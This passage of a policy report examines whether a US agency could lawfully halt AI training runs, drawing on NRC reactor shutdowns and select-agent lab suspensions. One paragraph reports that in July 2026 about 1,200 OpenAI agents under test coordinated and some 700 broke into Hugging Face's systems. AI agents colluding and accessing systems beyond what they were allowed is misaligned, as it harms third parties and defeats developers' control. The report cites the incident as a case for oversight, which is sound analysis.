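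The test courts apply would also depend on the reason for the halt. If the agency stopped a run because intruders had reached the weights, the order would be unrelated to what the model might write, and courts would ask only whether it served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that this test applied and unanimously upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The Court gave substantial weight to Congress's judgment about national security.

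If the agency stopped a run because a checkpoint could explain how to make a pathogen, a court might decide that the agency was regulating the content of speech. The government would then need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think the government could meet that test. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills. The government did not have to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. The argument is stronger for biological weapons than for loss of control over AI, which Mark and Scher worry some judges would find too speculative.

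The evidence has changed since they wrote in September 2025 that no one had demonstrated AI causing destruction. Perez recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents being tested found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident falls well short of a catastrophe, but a government lawyer could now cite it as a real escape from a developer's controls.

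Congress could further reduce the risk by including the safeguards that courts require when officials license speech: clear standards, quick decisions, access to a court and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Courts would probably strike down a halt triggered by a model's political opinions, whatever safeguards the law included.

### Whether a halt takes the developer's property

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The owner of an idle cluster of 100,000 chips would lose a great deal of money and might demand compensation. Such a claim would not lift the order to halt training, because the usual remedy is a later payment.

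A takings claim would probably fail if the halt were temporary. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), regional planners had stopped landowners from building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while drafting new rules. The Supreme Court refused to treat the moratorium as an automatic taking. Courts instead consider how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took. A developer under a halt could still use its chips for other work or rent them out, which would reduce the loss.

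In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988), the Federal Circuit denied compensation to a group of companies that had built a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, to reprocess spent reactor fuel. In 1977 President Carter opposed commercial reprocessing because it separates plutonium, and the NRC ended the licensing proceedings. The companies sued for the value of the plant. They had never held a license to operate it, and the court recognized no property right to use it in a way that endangered the public.

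Companies that bought chips before any AI licensing law existed could argue, more justifiably than the Barnwell investors, that they had no warning. Congress could weaken that objection with a transition period for training runs already under way. An order to hand over model weights for the government's own use would give companies a much stronger claim than an order to pause.

### Vague powers, penalties and the courts since 2024

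Congress may not delegate its lawmaking power, so it has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground. The Atomic Energy Act shows how little guidance can be enough. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit described the act as nearly unique in leaving the regulator so "free of close prescription in its charter", and upheld the agency's decision.

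Some justices want a stricter test for delegating power to agencies, but they were in the minority in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Court voted six to three to uphold a program in which the Federal Communications Commission sets charges to fund telephone and internet service, because Congress had specified whom the program should serve and what it should provide. A law telling an AI agency to prevent the theft of model weights, AI assistance with mass-casualty weapons, and loss of human control would very likely be upheld, while one telling it to stop training "in the public interest" would be more open to challenge.

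Clear wording has also become more important because courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* ended that practice in 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Agencies still do the technical work, and Congress can still delegate a judgment explicitly, as it did when it told the NRC to secure adequate protection. But if a statute let an agency halt "training" without defining the word, a judge would decide whether it covered later adjustments to a finished model or using one model to produce data for another.

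Presidents cannot count on old emergency laws to fill gaps in their statutory authority. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a 1977 statute allowing the President to regulate imports in an emergency did not authorize tariffs. A government that used a general emergency law to stop AI training would face similar questions about whether Congress had meant to authorize that.

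In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant accused of securities fraud had a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission sought civil penalties, so the agency could not impose them through its own judges. A stop order prevents harm rather than punishing past conduct, and courts have traditionally issued such orders without a jury. Congress could therefore let an AI agency halt a training run itself, without waiting for a trial, but require it to seek large fines in federal court.

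## The record of nuclear shutdowns

The NRC rarely orders a running power reactor to shut down. It issued shutdown orders for five reactors on a single day in 1979, eight years before it ordered the shutdown of Peach Bottom. Three Mile Island Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* incorrectly calls the Peach Bottom order "the first and only occasion" on which the NRC issued such an order.

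### Five reactors and one arithmetic error

The engineering firm Stone & Webster had designed all five: Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. It had used a computer program to calculate the stress an earthquake would put on pipes in the safety systems. An earthquake shakes a plant sideways and up and down at once, and the program calculated the load from each motion and added the loads with their plus and minus signs. A sideways load of +10 and a vertical load of −8 would give a total of 2. But the two loads may not cancel out in a real earthquake, so the engineers should have added their sizes, which gives 18, or taken the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 13.

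The NRC took months to understand the error. In October 1978, Stone & Webster told the manager of Beaver Valley that it had found a mistake while checking the effect of some unexpectedly heavy valves. Duquesne Light, the plant's owner, reported this to the NRC, said in November that the report had been mistaken, and said in December that it had fixed the problem. The December report mentioned that two computer programs combined loads differently, but NRC staff learned what that meant only at a meeting on March 8, 1979. The next day they learned that the same program had been used for the other four reactors. Over the following days, NRC reviewers at Stone & Webster's Boston offices found several pipes stressed beyond allowable limits.

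On March 13, five days after the meeting, the NRC issued the orders. Surry 1 had 48 hours to reach cold shutdown and had to stay there until its owner recalculated the stresses and repaired any piping that failed the new test. The order took effect immediately and did not accuse the owner of a violation. At most three of the five reactors were running, because Surry 2 was down for repairs and Duquesne Light had stopped Beaver Valley on March 9.

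In a letter to Representative John Dingell, the chairman of the NRC (1979) explained why milder measures would not have been enough, contrary to what Stone & Webster's witnesses had told Congress. Running the reactors at lower power would have left the pipes at the same temperature and pressure, and so under the same stress. Keeping watch for an earthquake would not have worked, because nobody could forecast one well enough. Extra staff might have helped after an accident, but they could not have made the pipes stronger.

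The NRC treated other plants more leniently. In April it asked every reactor owner about similar errors, and early replies suggested that about two dozen plants had used some version of the faulty method, half of them extensively. It told those owners to plan how to recheck their equipment and upgrade it where necessary. The five reactors needed more than 200 new computer runs. The NRC estimated that Maine Yankee could restart by the end of April and the others by early June, but only if nobody requested a hearing and no pipes needed changes.

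### How many orders there have been

The number of nuclear shutdowns depends on what counts as one. The table lists formal orders that required power reactors to shut down, or stay shut, until their owners had dealt with a safety problem.

| Date | Reactors | Running when the order came | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1979 | Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick, Maine Yankee, Surry 1 and 2 | At most three | Faulty earthquake calculations |
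| July 1979 | Three Mile Island 1 | None | Doubts about the owner after the accident at Unit 2 |
| August 1982 | San Onofre 1 | None | Equipment too weak for an earthquake |
| March 1987 | Peach Bottom 2 and 3 | One | Operators asleep on duty |

By this count, the NRC has twice ordered running reactors to shut down indefinitely, and those orders stopped at most four reactors.

The count of shutdowns is larger if it includes short stops for inspection and shutdowns that owners had already promised. In January 1975, within days of opening, the NRC told the owners of 23 boiling water reactors to shut them within about three weeks and look for cracked pipes. After the Three Mile Island accident, several owners of reactors of the same make promised to shut them for modifications, and the NRC turned the promises into orders. In 1988 it issued a similar order, effective immediately, confirming a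 licensee's spoken promise to suspend reactor operations until it had resolved all safety questions (NRC 2020).

### Shutdowns without an order

The NRC usually records a company's promises in a confirmatory action letter rather than an order. These promises often include keeping the reactor shut until the agency is satisfied. A company that breaks one does not automatically violate its license, but it can expect an order. A letter is faster because the agency does not have to set out a legal case or offer a hearing.

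Using a confirmatory action letter to keep a reactor shut also leaves the public with less say. In 2012 such a letter kept San Onofre 2 and 3, in California, shut after a steam generator tube leaked. The owner proposed to restart one of them at 70% power. In May 2013 a licensing board ruled that the NRC's review of the plan amounted to changing the plant's license, which would have given opponents a right to a hearing. The owner permanently closed both reactors the following month, and the commissioners later set the ruling aside as moot.

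Most long shutdowns have begun without any order. Lochbaum (2006), in *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope*, a study for the Union of Concerned Scientists, counted every outage of a year or more since 1966. He found 51, at 41 of the 130 power reactors that the federal government had licensed. They fall into three groups:

- In 36 cases, the owner had to fix many problems that had built up over years of poor maintenance or management.
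- In 11 cases, it had to repair or replace a major component, such as a steam generator.
- In four cases, it was recovering from an accident or other damaging event.

The shortest outage lasted a year and four days, at Maine Yankee in the 1990s. Half lasted about 1.8 years or less. The longest, at Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama, began in 1985 and was still under way when Lochbaum wrote. Only the two outages at Peach Bottom appear to have begun with an NRC shutdown order. Four of the five reactors that the agency shut in 1979 returned to service too soon to be on the list. The fifth, Surry 2, is on it because of its steam generators.

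A voluntary shutdown can turn into something closer to an ordered one, as happened to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. In 1985 the NRC planned to audit safety equipment at the company's Sequoyah plant. The company hired consultants to check the plant first, and their results were so bad that it shut down both reactors. It then tried to limit repairs to the equipment in question, but the NRC insisted on wider changes in management and asked for an independent review, which the company refused. NRC inspectors then found more than 60 problems in a single system. The reactors stayed shut until 1988, and the company could not decide on its own when to restart them.

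The nuclear industry attacked the study. *On The UCS Report* (2006), a post on the industry trade association's blog, NEI Nuclear Notes, reported that colleagues were calling it "bogus" and "backward-looking". Atomic Insights' *Discussion about the UCS report about "unlearned lessons"* challenged the Union of Concerned Scientists' claim that long outages showed no signs of stopping. Lochbaum's dates support that criticism, since only one of the 51 outages began after 1997. But that outage was at Davis-Besse, where the NRC had nearly issued a shutdown order.

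### Davis-Besse: the order that the NRC drafted and dropped

The core of a reactor like Davis-Besse sits in a steel vessel with a lid called the head. The machinery that moves the control rods works through tubes in the head called nozzles. In 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running partway around some of its nozzles. If a crack ran all the way around, the pressure inside the vessel could blow the nozzle out and let the cooling water escape.

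That August, the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. A proper inspection required a shutdown. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it was due to refuel the reactor anyway.

The evidence against waiting was strong but indirect. According to the General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had a leak too. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* (July 2002), a critique, adds that the company's inspections had covered 94% of the nozzles in 1996, 72% in 1998 and 65% in 2000. Deposits of boric acid, a chemical added to the cooling water, hid the rest.

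The plant's license prohibited any leak through the walls of the cooling system. But NRC officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak before they could order a shutdown on that ground, and they could get the proof only by shutting down the reactor. GAO called this a Catch-22. The staff therefore drafted an order on the broader ground that the plant might be in a hazardous condition, and sent it to the commissioners on November 21.

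At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy about the draft and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to shut down the reactor by February 16. Until then, it would run the reactor 7 degrees Fahrenheit cooler to slow the growth of cracks and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days. An NRC official later told GAO that the measures were "window dressing". The NRC also learned afterwards that the operator would do this on top of his normal duties.

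FirstEnergy shut down the reactor on February 16, 2002. On March 7 it discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor vessel head. The acid had gone through about six inches of carbon steel and reached a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold back the pressure, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

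On March 13, the NRC sent a confirmatory action letter under which FirstEnergy needed the agency's approval to restart the reactor (NRC, 2002). The agency gave it two years later. ISHN's *NRC seeks $5.45 million fine* put the cost of the outage at $600 million, so the fine, a record for the agency, was less than 1% of that. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that the company had corrected the organizational failings behind the damage.

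### Why the NRC did not issue the order

The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, reported on the decision in December 2002. He concluded that the agency had allowed the delay "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that officials had informally begun to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although the legal test was whether they still had reasonable assurance of safety. The head of the reactor office told Bell that he had never intended to issue the order because he lacked a legal basis for it, but the agency's lawyers and the other responsible officials had all approved the draft.

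The commissioners rejected most of this. Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, replied for them that the staff experts had unanimously agreed that the reactor could run safely until February 16. The August request had expressly allowed owners to argue for a later date. The inspection found nozzle cracks of the size and type the staff had predicted, and nobody at the agency had known about the corrosion. Meserve denied that the NRC required absolute proof and said it would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified the delay. He conceded that the staff should have written down its reasons sooner and made sure it understood the company's safety measures.

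GAO could not settle the dispute over money because it found no records that supported or refuted the inspector general's finding. The NRC had not documented the meeting at which it decided to let the reactor run into 2002, and it took a year to send FirstEnergy its assessment. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so it used its rules for reviewing license changes. In September 2001 the staff had concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of the five safety principles in those rules. GAO could not tell whether or how FirstEnergy's offer had changed that conclusion.

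The staff's risk estimates did not clearly support waiting either. The staff put the chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of cooling water at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that such a loss would damage the core at 1 in 370. Together, these add a core damage risk of about 1 in 18,500 per year. The NRC's guidance would normally rule out a license change that added more than 1 in 100,000. Officials answered that the risk would last only seven weeks and that they had tolerated higher temporary risks elsewhere. GAO's consultants thought even the staff's estimate was too low because it ignored corrosion. The NRC (2004) complained that a draft of the GAO report was not balanced.

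A December inspection would have found the hole seven weeks earlier. Meserve had a fair point that the staff judged the nozzle cracks correctly, but the inspection was meant to reveal what was happening under the deposits. The NRC was also relying on a company that misled it. In a later $28 million settlement, FirstEnergy admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly given the agency false information to keep the reactor running past December 31, according to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC*.

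GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, and the NRC disagreed. An AI statute could make a missed inspection sufficient grounds for a halt. A developer that had not let inspectors examine a training cluster by a set date would have to pause training, and the regulator would not first have to prove what the inspectors would have found.

### Recent enforcement and materials licenses

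The NRC now issues mostly notices and small fines. Its more serious measures, which it calls "escalated" actions, range from notices of significant violations to orders that suspend or revoke a license, according to NRC's *Issued Significant Enforcement Actions*. NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 counts 73 escalated actions, including three confirmatory orders and 14 notices with proposed fines totaling $188,000, or about $13,400 per notice. The count fell to 71 in 2025, slightly above the five-year average, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). These totals cover individuals and users of radioactive materials as well as reactor owners.

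A confirmatory order usually records a settlement. In July 2025, after two days of mediation over a wrongly positioned valve, the NRC issued one to the Quad Cities plant in Illinois. The owner agreed to wide-ranging improvements, and the agency dropped six apparent violations and imposed no fine.

No reactor is currently near the point at which the NRC's manual calls for a shutdown order. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, the NRC placed 90 of the 95 reactors in its oversight program in the best performance category for 2025 and the other five in the second. These ratings may reflect real improvement, but the NRC also rated Davis-Besse's owner a good performer while acid was corroding the reactor head.

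Suspensions of materials licenses are harder to count nationally because states handle most of them. The NRC has suspended licenses when a licensee's failures hurt someone. In November 1992, a clinic in Indiana, Pennsylvania, left a radioactive source inside a cancer patient, who died. The following January, the NRC suspended the clinic operator's license, effective immediately. A regulator can stop a clinic or an industrial radiographer more easily than a power plant, because the cost is smaller and patients or customers can usually go elsewhere.

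### Credible threat or reluctant regulator

The NRC may issue few orders because companies believe that it would issue one if they refused to cooperate. In 2001 it drafted orders for Davis-Besse and for two reactors owned by another company, Dominion. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* reports that Dominion shut both for inspection before the deadline. The Tennessee Valley Authority stopped Sequoyah before the NRC's auditors arrived. If these cases are typical, the number of orders greatly understates how much the power achieves.

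Other cases suggest that officials hesitate because shutdowns are expensive. Lochbaum estimated that the 51 long outages cost nearly $82 billion in lost revenue over almost 135 reactor-years, or about $1.7 million a day for each reactor. The owners' net loss would have been smaller, since an idle reactor uses no fuel. According to Lochbaum, California's utility regulator threatened in 1984 to stop customers from paying for San Onofre 1 unless it was running by the end of the year. The NRC then allowed a restart even though the owner had not met the terms of the 1982 order and the agency's general counsel doubted that the decision would survive in court. In the 1990s, the NRC required the owner of the Salem plant in New Jersey to correct 43 technical problems before restarting it. GAO found that the agency had known about 38 of them before the shutdown, including two for almost seven years.

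Both explanations are partly right. The threat works on a company that expects the NRC to follow through, but it is weaker against one willing to argue, as FirstEnergy was. The quality of the evidence also matters. In 1979 the staff could point to a specific mistake in the calculations, and within days new calculations showed overstressed pipes. In 2001 the staff had to infer the condition of one reactor from that of six others. An AI agency would often have to make a similar inference, judging what a model might do from tests of similar models.

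A low number of orders therefore cannot show whether a stop power is working. It would be more useful to know how often officials drafted an order and then dropped it, what the company offered in return, and whether it kept its word. Congress could require an AI agency to record its reasons each time it drops an order and report them to an outside auditor. With such records, GAO could have answered most of the questions it had to leave open.

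## The record of select agent suspensions

The Federal Select Agent Program rarely suspends laboratories, though it does so more often than the NRC orders reactors to shut down. The program published no yearly totals for its first 13 years. It issued its first annual report in June 2016, after an internal review at CDC and advice from a federal committee, according to CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016). Ten reports now cover 2015 to 2024.

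### Ten years of inspections

The Federal Select Agent Program made 196 inspections in 2024 and did not suspend or revoke any registrations. In 141 of the inspections, inspectors mainly checked the parts of a laboratory's registration where they most expected problems. The program referred one laboratory with failures in its inventory and records to Department of Agriculture investigators, who can pursue fines. It also told the FBI about 14 security matters, nine of which were losses of select agents. The others included a trespasser and a suspected phishing email.

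The table covers every year of the annual reports except 2017.

| Year | Registered organizations | Inspections | New suspensions | Losses reported | People refused access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 291 | 216 | 3 | 12 | 16 |
| 2016 | 276 | 181 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| 2018 | 253 | 206 | 5 (all partial) | 8 | 24 |
| 2019 | 247 | 189 | 1 | 13 | 27 |
| 2020 | 244 | 149 | 0 | 13 | 12 |
| 2021 | 233 | 206 | 2 | 8 | 22 |
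| 2022 | 234 | 197 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| 2023 | 226 | 197 | 0 | 8 | 17 |
| 2024 | 230 | 196 | 0 | 9 | 18 |

That makes 14 suspensions in nine years, or about one for every 124 inspections. The two in 2021 are probably the ones whose letters became public. The program has suspended nobody in the three years since, though it revoked one registration in 2023.

Part of the explanation is that the program has a milder alternative, much as the NRC has its confirmatory action letters. A laboratory with serious, repeated failings that pose no imminent danger can volunteer for a corrective action plan, which sets deadlines for fixing them. If it declines, it has 30 days to fix the problems or face suspension or revocation. About 20 laboratories entered such plans in the nine years. One of the two laboratories with a plan in 2024 had been on it since 2020.

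The pandemic also limited what inspectors could see. They carried out only 43 of their 149 inspections entirely on site in 2020, and 19 of 206 in 2021. In 2025 a 43-day lapse in government funding limited the program's work again. It issued 164 inspection reports that year, which contained two findings that called for immediate action, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2026). The program sent 88% of the reports within its target of 30 business days. In 2015 CDC found that its own division was missing a 30-day target for 20% to 30% of reports.

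Most reported accidents happen outside registered laboratories. In 2024 the program received 273 reports of releases, a term that includes needle pricks, spills and animal bites. Registered laboratories sent 83, and unregistered organizations, such as hospital laboratories testing patients' samples, sent the other 190. Of the 945 people who received monitoring or treatment afterwards, 876 worked at unregistered organizations. None of them fell ill. Releases made one laboratory worker ill in 2020 and another in 2023, but the program says that no worker has died from select agent work in a regulated laboratory since it began in 2003.

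Nobody reported a theft in any of the nine years, but a theft could go unnoticed because a thief could take a trace of a bacterial culture and leave the vial looking untouched. The program attributed almost all the reported losses to bookkeeping errors or to samples that staff had used up or destroyed.

The annual reports also leave out the names of the laboratories. Scott Becker, the head of the Association of Public Health Laboratories, welcomed the first report as a step towards openness, according to Metro US's *First ever biosafety report details 199 mishaps with toxic agents*. Richard Ebright, a biosafety expert at Rutgers University, objected that it didn't name the facilities that had losses or suspensions, WKYC reported. Without the names, outsiders can count the suspensions but usually can't find out whether a particular one was justified or came too late. The two best-known suspensions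 are exceptions.

### Texas A&M, 2007

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University was infected with *Brucella* during an experiment in a high-containment laboratory. According to the Federation of American Scientists, university officials learned of the infection but broke the program's rules by not reporting it to CDC. The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Austin, uncovered the case in April 2007 through a state public records request. Texas A&M told CDC that month, a year after doctors had confirmed the illness.

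CDC ordered Texas A&M to stop its *Brucella* work on April 20, according to AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007). In June the Sunshine Project learned of a second incident, in which blood tests had shown that three researchers had been exposed to *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever. On June 30, after considering the university's response to its inspection, CDC extended the order to all select agent work on campus. It doubted that the university had an adequate plan to keep unauthorized people away from the agents or to monitor its workers' health. A CDC spokesman said that the agency had never issued such a broad suspension before, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*.

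CDC's inspectors returned for five days in July and published a 21-page report on August 31. They found that researchers had studied both bacteria without the required approval. EHS Today's *University Agrees to Pay $1 Million for Lab Safety Breaches* (2008) adds that vials of *Brucella* were missing, that unauthorized workers had access to infectious agents, and that staff had improperly stored both dangerous agents and infected animals. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services also alleged that researchers had turned select agents into aerosols without approval. Such experiments are particularly risky because people can inhale the agents.

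In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, then a record, while denying liability. It still could not resume work. According to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses*, its president expected a CDC team to visit in early March to check whether it had corrected the problems. The general suspension therefore lasted at least eight months, and the halt to *Brucella* work lasted more than ten.

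CDC acted quickly once it knew about the infection, but it took 14 months to find out. It found out only because an outside group requested records from a public university, and a private company would not have had to answer such a request.

### Fort Detrick, 2019

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, studies some of the most dangerous viruses and bacteria, including Ebola. In May 2018 a storm flooded the steam plant that sterilized its laboratories' wastewater. Research stopped for months while the institute set up a replacement that used chemicals. The new system required staff to change some laboratory procedures.

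CDC inspectors visited in June 2019 and found that staff were not following the new procedures consistently. The chemical system had mechanical faults and had leaked, although the Army said nothing had escaped from the laboratories. Workers had also missed periodic retraining. An inspection report that journalists later obtained also described containment failures. One worker without a respirator had repeatedly leaned into a room where colleagues were working on a monkey on a necropsy table, and staff had propped open a door while removing waste.

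In July CDC ordered the institute to stop all work with select agents. When the suspension became public in August, CDC cited national security as its reason for withholding the details. The Army said the failures had not endangered anyone outside the institute.

CDC allowed the institute to resume some research on a limited scale in November 2019, about four months after the order. The institute returned to full operation in late March 2020, roughly eight months after the order. These dates fit the program's annual reports, which list one new full suspension in 2019 and one partial suspension still in force at some point in 2020.

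A staged return suited the problem because CDC could watch the institute's retrained staff handle a few studies with working equipment before allowing the rest. The NRC did the same when it first limited Peach Bottom to 35% power. The case also shows that the program will stop an important government laboratory before anyone falls ill. CDC had good evidence because its inspectors had seen the leaks and read the training records themselves.

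### Anthrax that was supposed to be dead

The select agent rules do not apply to an agent that a laboratory has killed. Researchers often need dead bacteria, for example to test a detector, and can send them to places that take few precautions. Until 2017 the program largely let each laboratory decide whether its method of killing worked.

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta prepared anthrax bacteria for such a test. It treated them with acid, saw no growth on its culture plates after 24 hours, and sent samples to two other CDC laboratories that were not equipped for live anthrax. The plates should then have gone into a sterilizer, but a worker had trouble opening its door and put them back in the incubator. A week later, on June 13, a colleague noticed bacteria growing on one plate. CDC might never have discovered the mistake if the sterilizer door had opened normally. Dozens of employees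 may have inhaled spores, though none became ill.

A second accident came to light while CDC was investigating the first. CDC's influenza laboratory had contaminated a sample of a mild bird flu virus with the deadly H5N1 strain and sent it to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory. The poultry researchers found the H5N1 and told the influenza laboratory in May, but CDC's leaders did not hear about it until July. On July 11 the agency's director, Tom Frieden, closed the two CDC laboratories where the accidents had happened and halted shipments of biological material from all of CDC's high-containment laboratories. He did this as the laboratories' manager, without waiting for the select agent program to suspend them.

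That same month, a government scientist clearing out a cold storage room at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland found six vials of smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s. Two still held live virus. The rules had for years forbidden anyone to keep them there, but the vials were missing from the program's inventory, so inspectors had no reason to look for them.

The largest failure involved Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that used radiation to kill anthrax spores before supplying them to other laboratories. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live bacteria from one of Dugway's samples and alerted CDC. The Defense Department then tested the 33 batches Dugway still had and found live spores in 17. It eventually traced more than a decade of shipments that might have contained live anthrax to 194 laboratories in every state and nine foreign countries, though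 nobody is known to have fallen ill.

Dugway had tested small samples of its batches, but the tests missed the few surviving spores. The program had inspected Dugway and missed the problem, because it had no control over shipments once Dugway certified the spores as dead. In September 2015 the Secretary of the Army suspended work with dangerous pathogens at nine Defense Department laboratories while they reviewed their safety.

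An AI statute could easily create the same gap. If a developer's own tests determined whether a model was harmless enough to be exempt from licensing, an error in those tests would also remove the model from the regulator's oversight. The regulator would need to approve the test method in advance and repeat some of the tests itself.

### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found a working laboratory with about 1,000 mice, rows of refrigerators, and vials labeled with the names of infections such as HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. A company called Prestige Biotech was using the building to store the equipment and stock of a failed maker of pregnancy and COVID-19 tests.

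Local officials struggled to get the CDC's attention, according to a 2023 congressional investigation. CDC investigators came that May and found labels for at least 20 potentially infectious agents, but no evidence of select agents. They did not test the samples. The congressional investigators considered this a serious mistake because many vials had no readable label and one freezer was marked "Ebola".

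According to CDC, the select agent program had no registration to suspend. A private laboratory generally needs no federal registration if it works only with unlisted pathogens and takes no federal money. The city and county closed the site under building and public health rules and got a court's permission to destroy its contents. In October 2023, federal prosecutors charged the man behind the company with selling misbranded tests and lying to the Food and Drug Administration, but not with possessing pathogens illegally.

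The case therefore exposed two weaknesses. The program had no way to find a laboratory that had never contacted it, and once someone else had found this one, the program's powers applied only if the freezers held agents on its list. A compute threshold for AI training would have the same weaknesses. An agency would first have to learn that a run was taking place, then show that it was large enough to need a license.

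### What the auditors recommended

Long before Reedley, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned in 2009 that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had, because the select agent program tracked only those that held listed agents. It recommended putting one body in charge of assessing the risks of such laboratories and the national need for them. When it checked again in 2013, no agency had taken on the job.

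In 2016 GAO examined how often laboratories had made the mistake behind Dugway, wrongly believing that they had killed a pathogen. The program knew of 10 incidents from 2003 to 2015. GAO found another 11, partly because laboratories did not have to identify such failures on the program's reporting form. It also found that the program had been inconsistent in referring these incidents for enforcement. GAO recommended clearer definitions, better reporting and more research on which methods work. Rules that took effect in 2017 require a laboratory to confirm its killing method with data from its own tests and to certify the material it treats. Those requirements make a repeat of Dugway less likely, although the laboratory still does the testing.

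In a broader 2017 audit, GAO found that the program had no joint strategic plan and had not determined whether its inspections focused on the most dangerous activities. GAO also criticized the program's lack of independence, since CDC and the Department of Agriculture run laboratories that the program regulates. The program published a strategic plan in November 2018, according to CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*. The large share of targeted inspections in 2024 suggests that it also acted on the concern about inspections.

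GAO's latest work in this area, *Public Health Preparedness*, released in October 2026, concerns used laboratory equipment that federal agencies donate or sell. In fiscal years 2022 to 2025, agencies sold export-controlled equipment to apparent resellers, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment*. Someone setting up an undeclared laboratory could buy such equipment without the program knowing. Sales records could help find such laboratories, much as chip sales records could help an AI agency find undeclared clusters.

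### How trouble comes to light

Of the failures described here, only the one at Fort Detrick came to light mainly through an inspection. An activist group exposed the one at Texas A&M, a customer discovered the one at Dugway, and a city employee noticed the hose in Reedley. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the inspectors, because problems they find early seldom make the news. Some of the thousands of failings they have recorded might have become disasters if nobody had looked. But their findings come from facilities that had already registered with the government.

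Even a declared laboratory may not know everything it has. In 2009 the Fort Detrick institute found vials that were not listed in its database, halted most of its research to count its stocks, and found more than 9,000 unrecorded samples. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) says that some of the undeclared agents that organizations have reported since 2003 came from laboratories that had stopped using them decades before the rules existed.

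CDC proposed in that document to define such a find as a "discovery" and to require anyone who makes one to report it. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *HHS/USDA Notices of Proposed Rulemaking*, the program also proposed a dedicated form. But an organization that reports a discovery also admits that it held the agent illegally. If officials punish every honest report, the next person to find an old vial has a reason to destroy it quietly, but laboratories have less reason to keep track of what they own if no report is punished.

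An AI agency would face the same choice when a developer's staff forgot to declare a checkpoint or a training run used more compute than planned. It could be lenient with developers that reported promptly and reserve heavy penalties for concealment. Texas A&M had known about its infected researcher for about a year without reporting the infection, so it would not have qualified for leniency. The agency would also need reports from people with less to lose than the developer, such as the developer's engineers, its outside testers and the owner of the data center.

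## The agencies behind the powers: independence, staff and the burden on licensees

A stop power works only if somebody notices the danger and an official then signs an order that may cost a company more than a million dollars a day. Whether they do depends partly on what else the agency is supposed to achieve, who pays for it and who can fire its leaders.

### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

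For 20 years the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted commercial reactors and judged their safety. *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025) illustrates the conflict with Fermi 1, a reactor that a group of utilities applied to build near Detroit in 1956. The Commission's expert safety committee reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The Commission withheld the report from Congress's atomic energy committee and Michigan's governor. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the groundbreaking while the application was under review, and the Commission then issued a conditional construction permit, which led to the unions' 1961 Supreme Court case. Two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted, though no radiation escaped, according to *Regulating Change and Changing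 Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026).

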